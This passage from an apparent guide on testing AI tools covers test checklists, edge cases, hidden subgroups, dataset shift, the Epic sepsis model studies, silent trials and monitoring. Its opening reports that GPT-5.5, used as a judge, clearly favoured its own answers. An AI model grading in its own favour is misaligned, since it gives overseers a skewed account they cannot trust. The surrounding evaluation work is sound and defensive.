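Feng and colleagues also had three language models repeat the physicians' task. The models generally picked the same best system as the physicians but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 clearly favored its own answers. A panel of AI judges is therefore a poor substitute for specialists, though this one would have picked the same winner.

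Specialist tools generally did better on two other tests. In NOHARM, according to Palmer, four clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. On Med Evidence Bench, the two medical systems had the highest overall scores but were inconsistent across levels. The NOHARM result is more persuasive because the researchers chose the questions independently and counted harm, including harm from omissions.

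A hospital still can't conclude that a specialist tool is better for its own doctors. The studies tested different tasks and didn't measure patient outcomes, and the tools have since changed. The hospital would learn more from a blind comparison on a few hundred of its own questions, with some of the claims in the answers traced to their sources, than from any published ranking.

### A checklist of tests

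Organisations outside medicine can also build tests from their own work. An engineering firm could use past design briefs, and a laboratory could use datasets from its unpublished projects. The test cases should stay private, because developers may train models on published ones. Testers should also record the model version, since an update can change the results.

| Possible failure | Test | Warning sign |
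|---|---|---|
| Memorised questions | Use new questions, and replace the correct option in old ones | The score falls much further than it does for human experts |
| Irrelevant cues | Remove the image or key data, then substitute data that call for a different answer | The model answers correctly without the data, or its answer does not change with them |
| Sensitivity to wording | Reorder the options and rephrase the request without changing its meaning | The advice changes |
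| Missing steps | Supply a full patient record, design brief or dataset without stating the problem, and score each step | The model finds the relevant facts but does not calculate, apply the rule or suggest the next step |
| Information lost by users | Have real users do the task, and compare the conversation with their final answer | The right answer appears in the conversation but not in the decision |
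| Misleading average | Report each type of task separately, then weight the results by the organisation's own workload | The ranking changes or one task has a very low score |
| Reward for length | Compare answers of similar length | A system loses its lead |
| Biased or hurried grading | Have experts grade a sample without knowing the source, and trace its main claims to the evidence | Highly rated answers contain claims that their sources do not support |

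## Testing rare cases and small subgroups

An organisation can run every test in that checklist and still miss a fault that affects one case in a thousand, because few or none of its test cases will be of that kind. To look for rare faults deliberately, testers need a written description of the conditions the tool is meant to handle.

### From an operational domain to a list of edge cases

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, write an operational domain as a table of conditions that the domain includes or excludes. If an excluded condition arises, people must not operate the system or must switch it off. Their example is software that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. Some of its rows are:

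| Condition | Include or exclude | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of each aircraft | Include | 10,000 to 66,000 feet |
| Horizontal airspeed of each aircraft | Include | 0 to 600 knots |
| Rate of climb or descent | Include | Up to 5,000 feet per minute |
| Position broadcasts by radio (ADS-B) | Include | Both aircraft |
| Adverse weather | Exclude | Any |

The domain covers every combination of the included values, so this one technically includes an aeroplane at 66,000 feet with no airspeed, which could not stay in the air. Testers can leave out impossible combinations if they record why. Werner and colleagues also assume that any condition missing from the table does not affect the system, an assumption that developers have to validate later.

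EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) defines an edge case as a rare value of one condition and a corner case as a rare combination of two or more. Many people call both edge cases. Testers can derive them by working down the table, and a hospital could do the same for a tool that reads screening mammograms:

| Kind of case | Collision avoidance | Screening mammogram |
|---|---|---|
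| Extreme value | The other aircraft descends at 5,000 feet per minute | Extremely dense breasts |
| Rare combination | Both aircraft turn near 10,000 feet while one climbs at the maximum rate | Extremely dense breasts, an implant and a metal clip from a biopsy |
| Missing or corrupt input | The other aircraft's broadcasts stop for ten seconds or repeat an old altitude | One of the standard views is missing or blurred |
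| Just outside the boundary | The other aircraft is at 9,900 feet | The patient has a lump, so this is a diagnostic examination and not a screening one |

Testers should write down the expected result for each case before running it. The expected result is a correct answer for cases inside the domain, and usually a warning or a refusal for corrupt inputs and cases outside the domain.

### The rule of three

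A tool that passes every test may still fail in use. As the earlier beam-sizing example showed, n error-free tests put the 95% upper bound on its failure rate p near 3/n, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. The 3 comes from setting the chance of n passes in a row to 5% and taking logarithms:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported a series of more than 30 operations without a complication. By the same rule, if a tool handles 300 cases without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. One failure in those cases would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

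The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that testers drew them at random from the tool's real workload. Ten scans from each of 30 patients are not 300 independent cases. Hand-picked cases are not a random sample. If experts write 300 difficult cases and the tool passes them all, the result is encouraging, but it does not set an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate in use, because nobody knows how often such cases occur or what the experts failed to imagine. Staff who pick clear, complete records make the test too easy. A developer who fixes the tool after each failure and reruns the same 300 cases until they all pass has shown only that the tool now handles those 300.

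### How an average hides a subgroup

Suppose a tool is right in 95% of cases in the main group, which makes up 98% of its workload, and in 60% of the other 2%. Its overall accuracy is:

0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60% = 94.3%

That is less than one point below 95%, although people in the small group face eight times the error rate. If the tool got every case in the small group wrong, overall accuracy would still be 93.1%.

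A random sample reveals little about such a group. A sample of 300 cases would include about six from the group. Even if the tool got all six right, its failure rate in the group could be as high as 39%. This figure comes from the exact formula, because the 3/n approximation is inaccurate for so few cases. Testers would need to sample about 15,000 cases at random to get 300 from the group.

### Subgroups that nobody recorded

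Testers can report results by group only if someone has recorded who belongs to each group. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) shows the danger of leaving a group unrecorded. It examines a model that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on patients with a drain, who made up 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set, and 0.77 on those without one. It therefore did worse on untreated patients, whose lives were most at risk.

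The team compared three ways of finding such groups. First, experts can label every important subtype in advance. On another dataset, this method showed that a hip-fracture model found 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of subtle ones. Second, experts can look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did. Third, a program can sort the images into clusters and compare the error rates. Clustering separated most of the patients with drains from those without, but it did not find the known subgroups in a set of bone X-rays.

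Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) developed the clustering method further in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts and had a program sort 22,281 test X-rays into 15 groups. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded facts such as age, race and other illnesses.

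The 61% is less alarming than it looks because the program sorted images partly by the model's own predictions, and the model had called nearly every image in that group positive. The figure therefore mainly measures how often those positive results were right, not how well the model works for a type of patient. The same applies to a result in the team's earlier study, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, where a skin-lesion model was right about only 5% of one group of 738 lesions. All but 17 of those lesions were benign, so the group consists mostly of false alarms.

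A more useful comparison in the 2026 study involved two groups of patients with support devices, such as tubes. The groups had similar recorded characteristics, but the model found 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. The records do not explain the difference, so a radiologist would have to examine the images to look for a cause.

### Subgroups in a commercial product

Those were research models, but Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, tested a commercial product, Transpara, on 24,427 screening mammograms at Johns Hopkins. About a fifth of the women had had breast surgery or had a biopsy clip. Among women without cancer, the tool gave an elevated risk score to 5.9% of those who had had surgery and 6.2% of those with a clip, compared with 2.7% of those with neither.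 A hospital that defined the tool's operational domain without mentioning surgery or clips would be assuming that they don't affect the tool's scores.

Ambinder and colleagues describe the tool's sensitivity as preserved, because it gave an intermediate or elevated score to between 90% and 92% of cancers in every group. But the surgery group had only 21 cancers and the clip group 20, so the true sensitivity for women who had had surgery could be as low as 71%. The study covered seven months, and at that rate the hospital would need more than eight years to record 300 cancers in the surgery group.

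Larger studies have the same difficulty. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. On one make of X-ray machine, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI than with human readers alone, a difference of two cancers out of 35. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI's estimated sensitivity in one deprivation group was 7 points higher than a human reader's, but the interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher, so the AI failed the test of being no worse than the reader. Both studies report no notable differences between subgroups, but for the smallest subgroups this is weak evidence that no difference exists.

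### Ways to obtain rare cases

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted collection, such as searching pathology records for cancers after surgery | Real cases with known outcomes | Slow, and limited to groups someone thought to search for |
| Cases written by experts | Quick, and can cover dangers that have not yet occurred | Limited by the experts' imagination |
| Simulation, such as thousands of computed aircraft encounters | Cheap, with control over every condition | Only as good as the simulator |
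| Synthetic data, such as real images with added faults | Testers can change one feature at a time | May lack whatever causes real failures |

Synthetic cases are good for checking a test method because the tester knows the right answer. In their 2025 study, Bissoto and colleagues added artificial hospital tags to X-rays so that a model would learn to associate the tags with disease. Their clustering program found the resulting errors without being given any information about the tags. This shows that the program can find a planted fault, but the faults that occur in hospitals may be different.

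Synthetic cases may not reveal the failures that real ones would. In the chatbot study by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were poor predictors of real people's results. In imaging, the cause of a failure may be hard to see and therefore hard to imitate. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped X-rays by how much of each image's signal lay in fine detail rather than broad shapes. Performance varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and disease mix, and visible or demographic differences did not readily explain the variation. A synthetic X-ray could look right to a radiologist and still have the wrong fine detail.

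Testers should therefore confirm a synthetic failure on real cases where they can, and should not count synthetic passes towards the rule of three. They can also create synthetic versions of real cases the tool has failed and check whether it fails them too. If it doesn't, the synthetic cases are missing something important.

### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting its requirements for machine learning. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from May 2024, covers three uses: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft and avoiding collisions between aircraft.

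A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational domain, and representative if its mix of cases matches real use. The two goals conflict because developers have to over-represent rare cases for a model to learn them. The project found no tool that measured either property directly, and experts had to interpret the indirect measures.

Testers face the same conflict and can resolve it by keeping two test sets. A random sample gives the failure rate in use, and a set with extra rare cases shows how the tool handles each group.

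The project also examined robustness, or whether a model's performance holds up when its inputs change. Mathematical methods can prove that certain alterations to an input will not change a model's answer, but for most models these proofs hold only close to a particular input. Such a proof might cover every small change in brightness to one photograph of a wing, which is more than anyone could test, but it would not cover a different photograph. Methods for bounding the drop in performance on new data gave precise results for moderately sized networks but inconclusive results for deep networks.

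According to the report, 95% accuracy is also hard to interpret if nobody knows which cases make up the 5% of errors. For a damage detector, missing a few small dents of every kind is very different from missing most lightning-strike damage.

### When the tool should decline

A tool can decline a case and pass it to an expert. The simplest rule checks the input against the operational domain, so an altitude of 9,900 feet or a missing view triggers a refusal. Another rule declines a case when the model's score indicates too little confidence. A stricter threshold reduces coverage, the share of cases the tool handles alone, and should reduce the error rate among those cases.

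Radiologists in the Johns Hopkins study read every mammogram, but its figures show what a hospital would risk by letting the tool clear some of them alone:

| Mammograms the tool clears alone | Coverage | Cancers among them | Cancers per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 14,984 (61%) | 17 of 205 | 1.1 |
| Low and intermediate scores | 23,505 (96%) | 107 of 205 | 4.6 |

Under the stricter rule, radiologists would read 39% of the mammograms overall but 48% of those from women with earlier surgery or a clip. Radiologists had found nine of the 17 cancers with low scores, so the hospital would avoid about 15,000 readings but miss those nine cancers. One threshold may also not suit every machine. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial tool on three devices with both general and device-specific thresholds.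 The study included only 130 cancers, too few to set a precise threshold for each device.

A rule based on scores works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and the evidence on that is mixed. Of the 18 cancers that the Johns Hopkins radiologists missed, Transpara gave eight a low score and marked the wrong part of the breast in another seven. In the 2026 study by Bissoto and colleagues, the two groups with the lowest accuracy had unusually high scores, so a rule that accepted results with high scores could have accepted many of the errors.

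Declining unusual inputs also solves only part of the problem. Halimi and colleagues found that their models often did worse on X-rays with an unusual signal, but did better on some datasets. Language models can also miss warning signs. When Abbas and colleagues altered a number in the source documents, the largest Qwen model they tested flagged the conflict in only about a quarter of cases. That model is small by current standards, so a hospital needs to test the product it uses.

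Such a test needs cases the tool should decline as well as cases it should answer. Suppose a tool declines 70 of 100 cases that need an expert and 90 of 900 that do not. Experts then receive 160 cases, fewer than half of which need an expert, and the other 30 cases that need one get an automatic answer. Testers have to report both kinds of mistake, because a tool that declined everything would catch all 100. They should also choose the threshold on one set of cases and check it on another, since a threshold tuned to a small set usually performs better on that set than it will in use.

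## Checking performance at the place of use and after changes

A tool that passes every test in one hospital can do much worse in another, or in the same hospital a year later, because the patients, equipment or working practices differ from those in the test data. Statisticians call this difference dataset shift. An organisation can find out how much it affects the tool only by measuring performance where people will use it, and again after any important change.

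### Three kinds of dataset shift

Let x stand for a tool's inputs, such as a scan or a concrete recipe, and y for the correct answer. P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) is how often each answer is correct, and P(y|x) is how likely each answer is for a given input. Any of these can change:

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(x) | A hospital's new scanner saves images in a different format | Convert the inputs, or retrain on the new ones |
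| Label shift | The frequency of outcomes, P(y) | Better cleaning cuts the share of contaminated cell cultures in a laboratory from 20% to 2% | Adjust the alarm threshold |
| Concept shift | The relation between them, P(y given x) | A concrete plant changes its cement supplier, and the same recipe now gives weaker concrete | Collect new results and retrain |

The kinds of shift overlap. In the laboratory, contaminated cultures look the same as before but are now rarer, so a cloudy culture is more likely to be harmless. P(y|x) has therefore changed too, but only because P(y) did. Concept shift is the hardest kind to notice when it occurs on its own, because the inputs look normal and the errors appear only when results come in. At the concrete plant, the results could take 28 days, which is when engineers usually test the strength.

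### How prevalence changes the meaning of a positive result

As with the citation verifier described earlier, the share of a tool's flags that are right depends on prevalence, the share of cases that have the condition. Suppose the laboratory's tool flags 90% of contaminated cultures (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of clean ones (its specificity). In 1,000 cultures:

| | 20% contaminated | 2% contaminated |
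|---|---|---|
| Contaminated and flagged | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Clean but flagged | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Flags that are right | 180/260 = 69% | 18/116 = 16% |

The general formula for the share of positive results that are right, called the positive predictive value, is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The tool distinguishes the cultures as well as before, but about five in six of its alarms are now false. To bring the share of true alarms back to 69% without missing more contamination, its specificity would have to rise from 90% to 99.2%. To estimate how many alarms will be false, a buyer therefore needs to know the local prevalence as well as the developer's sensitivity and specificity.

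### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record software many American hospitals use, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Epic's reported accuracy as an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

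Researchers at the university tested the model on 38,455 admissions to their own hospital. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), they report an AUROC of 0.63. With the alert threshold set at 6, the model flagged 18% of admissions but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). About 12% of the admissions it flagged had sepsis.

Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. The university's team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

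According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold and without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, because that measure takes every threshold into account. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, which works out to one for every 38 alerts.

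University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study, which found that the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. This was probably because the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected that suspicion. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model was also less accurate at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

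### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it at four health systems that had retrained it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested a locally trained version at Mass General Brigham (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested it at Tufts Medicine without local training (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

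| | Hospital visits | AUROC per visit | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged visits that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version of the model is clearly better. On the same patients, Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. But to catch 60% of cases with the new version, the four health systems needed different thresholds: 14, 29, 35 and 37. A hospital like the one that needed 14 would catch far fewer cases if it used 37. The new version also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, and at the University of Michigan 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before they had a usable score.

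The result also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same visits and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The definition with the highest AUROC fit the fewest visits (1.2%), so a smaller share of alerts was correct than under the definition used in the table.

A more serious problem is that these figures measure performance over a whole visit, whereas clinicians see individual alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues tested whether each prediction was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Dutta's team got 0.84 with the same eight-hour window. Local training may explain some of the difference. Tuttle's team also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, which may have lowered the score by reducing the benefit of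 predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common.

Wong's team recommends muting repeat alerts for a set period, such as eight hours. In the Tufts data, muting lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that mattered. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the model with muting switched on.

Epic's separate model for children has also done poorly in an outside test. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* of 166,943 emergency visits in New York, in which the model identified 36% of 189 sepsis cases and 3% of its alerts were correct. Epic objected that the researchers used different sepsis criteria from the model's and that each hospital configures the model for its own patients. The article lists as a strength that 99% of children without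 an alert did not have sepsis, but only about one visit in 900 involved sepsis, so a tool that never raised an alert would have done at least as well on that measure.

Hospitals also need to know which version they have. Wong's team reported that in August 2025, 95 organisations used the second version for adults and more than 100 still used the first. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that a review of outside tests of Epic's tools found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of those tests concerned its first-generation models.

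### Models trained on data of unknown origin

A hospital can't judge whether its patients differ from those in a model's training data unless it knows who the training patients were. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model research* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets, on stroke and diabetes, from Kaggle, a site where anyone can upload data. Neither dataset included any information about when, where, why or how the data were collected. The study found 125 published prediction models built on them. There was evidence that three had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one.

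Retraction Watch's *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that the datasets contained thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values, which is unusual for real patient data. Ahmed and colleagues say such anomalies suggest partial fabrication. The evidence of clinical use is less detailed. One paper stated that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that its model had diagnosed a stroke, and a third that its researchers were introducing their model at a heart clinic. These statements don't show how many patients the models affected.

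Researchers usually test a model on a part of the dataset they set aside, which may not reveal that the data are invented because the test cases are invented too. Duplicates make this worse, because the same patient can appear in both the training and test data. When Gibson and his colleague Adrian Barnett raised concerns about one paper, an author replied that 25 other articles had used the same dataset. The journal later retracted the paper because its authors could not establish where the data came from.

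Kaggle said that synthetic data are legitimate for developing and comparing methods but are not meant as evidence for medical decisions. QUT (2026), the researchers' university, reports that journals had retracted seven of the articles by July 2026. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that two stroke risk calculators based on the data were still online. Gibson and colleagues recommend never guiding care with a model based solely on such data. This rule is sensible because a hospital would otherwise have to find out for itself everything that the training data should have shown.

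### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases and the organisation records its outputs, but the people doing the work don't see them. The trial shows how the tool handles local data without putting anyone at risk from its advice.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on images set aside from its original dataset. In the silent trial, the AUROC fell to 0.50 because the model classed every kidney as obstructed. If doctors had followed its predictions, every infant would have become a candidate for surgery.

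The team suspected three changes: the new patients were younger, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the images were in a different format. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.84 without adding age and side to the model. The file format accounted for nearly all of the failure, and a doctor looking at the images might not have suspected it.

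The team had used the first trial's data to find the fix, so it could not also use that data to prove that the fix worked. It retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new patients, where the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.92.

Other fields can use the same method. An engineering firm could run a beam-sizing tool alongside its normal design work and compare the tool's beam sizes with the engineers' once they have finished. A laboratory could have an AI system analyse each new dataset before its scientists do and keep the results sealed. Both organisations should base the number of cases on the failure rate they need to rule out, as explained earlier.

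*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes that silent trials lack formal guidance and that their methods vary widely. The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes CANAIRI, a project that is writing guidance and whose leader would like silent trials to become mandatory.

### Comparison with current practice, then limited use

An accurate tool may still add nothing to what clinicians already do. In the 2021 sepsis study, the model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but 660 of them had received antibiotics in time anyway. Because the tool does not influence clinicians during a silent trial, testers can count the cases that only the tool caught and those that only the clinicians caught, and measure how much earlier the tool gave its warning.

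The evidence on the revised sepsis model is mixed. Wong and colleagues found that its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Its correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those signs. But in a silent trial, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis.

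A silent trial can't show whether anyone would act on the tool's advice or whether patients would benefit. To find out, the organisation has to use the tool, preferably in one place first. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* describes a hospital group that introduced another Epic model, which detects patients who are getting worse, at one hospital and then at ten more. Among high-risk patients, deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of stays with a visit from an emergency team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. The extra visits are a plausible cause of the fall in deaths, but the report mentions no randomised comparison, so other changes in care could have contributed.

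These steps are still needed after regulatory approval. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes a study that found researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices for clinical effectiveness.

Before limited use begins, the organisation should decide what would make it stop. Suppose a sepsis alarm caught 60% of cases in a silent trial, so the hospital expects it to catch about 24 of the next 40. The hospital could agree to suspend the alarm if it catches 17 or fewer. This rule would have about a 2% chance of suspending an alarm that still catches 60% of cases, and about a 69% chance of suspending one that now catches only 40%. Raising the threshold would make either suspension more likely. Some events, such as an alert attached to the wrong patient's record, should end limited use immediately.

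### Monitoring after release

After release, an organisation can watch three signals, which arrive at different speeds:

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages, missing values and file formats | The same day | A change in what the inputs mean |
| Overrides and the reasons for them | Within days | Errors that reviewers don't notice |
| Outcomes | Days for sepsis, years for some cancers or a cracked beam | Harm that occurs before the results arrive |

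Checking the inputs would have revealed the kidney model's new file format on the first day, but it would not reveal a change in a plant's cement if the recipe stayed the same.

Override rates are hard to interpret on their own. If doctors go from rejecting 10% of recommendations to rejecting 3%, the tool may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped checking. The hospital can find out which by having an expert review a random sample of accepted recommendations. A sudden rise in overrides is easier to investigate if doctors record their reasons for rejecting recommendations.

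When outcomes take years to appear, testers can measure a closely related result that appears sooner. *AI as an intervention* suggests this for silent trials, and it also works for monitoring. For example, an engineering firm can have an engineer independently recalculate a few of the tool's designs every month rather than wait for beams to fail.

Small organisations also have few outcomes to work with. Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis model's accuracy every week for 24 weeks, with an average of 243 sepsis cases a week, and detected no drift. At a hospital with five cases a week, the weekly figure would vary widely by chance, so the hospital should combine several months of data or share results with other hospitals.

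Using a tool can also distort the outcomes used to judge it. The usual research definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient without sepsis, the patient may count as a case and the alert as correct. If quick treatment prevents sepsis, a useful alert may count as a false alarm. Wong's team acknowledges the first problem but found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced. A hospital can reduce both problems by having experts review a sample of cases without seeing the alerts.

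### Changes made by the supplier

A tool can also change while the patients and equipment stay the same. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered under the same name. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. A major cause was that the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person could have deleted the marks, but a program that ran the answers automatically would have failed. Both versions are now out of date, but any hospital or firm that uses a supplier's language model still faces the risk that the model may change without a change of name.

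The organisation should ask for a fixed version and notice of any change. Before switching, it can rerun its private test cases on the new version, including tests of whether answers still follow the documents supplied. It can then run both versions on live cases while showing users the output of only one. When the four health systems in Wong's study replaced the first sepsis model, they kept it producing scores in the background so the researchers could compare the two models on the same patients.

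An American manufacturer of AI regulated as a medical device can get some updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In its guidance, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, how it will develop and test each one, and the possible benefits and risks of each. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, it could retrain a model on images from a new scanner if the model passes the agreed tests.

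A plan of this kind limits what the manufacturer may change but doesn't test the changed software on a particular hospital's patients. It also doesn't cover software that the FDA exempts from device rules, including some tools that show clinicians the basis for each recommendation. For exempt software, the hospital has to require notice of updates in its contract.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many proposals for assigning responsibility and retiring models, but limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change or withdraw them in practice.

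### Rechecking advice when its source changes

A recommendation can also become wrong when its source changes. A program can use the evidence records described earlier to list the affected recommendations.

Suppose a future liver guideline raises the threshold for a second test from 1.3 to 1.5, and a hospital has 900 records that cite the old threshold. Because the records contain each patient's score, the program can find the patients whose advice would change. The patient who scored 2.37 would still need the test, but a patient of the same age who scored 1.4 no longer would, and a doctor could review that case before the appointment.

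If the guideline instead lowered the threshold to 1.1, the affected patients would be those who scored between 1.1 and 1.3 and were told they needed no further test. A hospital could not find these patients if it kept records only when the system recommended an action, so it should also keep records when the system recommends no action.

Engineers can use the traceability matrix in the same way. The floor beam described earlier sags by 21.1 mm, and the code allows span/250, or 24 mm. If a new edition reduced the limit to span/300, or 20 mm, the beam would no longer comply, and the engineer could use the matrix to find every other beam that depends on that clause. Whether the engineer has to change them depends on the project. A new edition usually applies to new designs, not finished buildings, but a correction to an unsafe rule may require a review of both.

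In research, the source that changes may be a dataset or a retracted paper. Gibson and colleagues found that 86 review articles had cited models based on the two Kaggle datasets. A review team that had recorded the dataset behind each model could quickly find the affected conclusions, without rereading every paper, and recalculate them.

Which answers a search can link to a withdrawn paper depends on what the system stored. In Ahmed and colleagues' system, most claims have no PubMed number, so a search of the visible citations would miss many claims that relied on the paper. Searching the stored facts behind each answer would find more of the affected answers, but also many that would have been the same without the paper.

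Neither search finds answers that came from the model's training, or old answers that a completely new guideline now contradicts. So after a major revision, the organisation should also ask the updated system a set of common questions on the subject and have an expert compare the answers with the new text.
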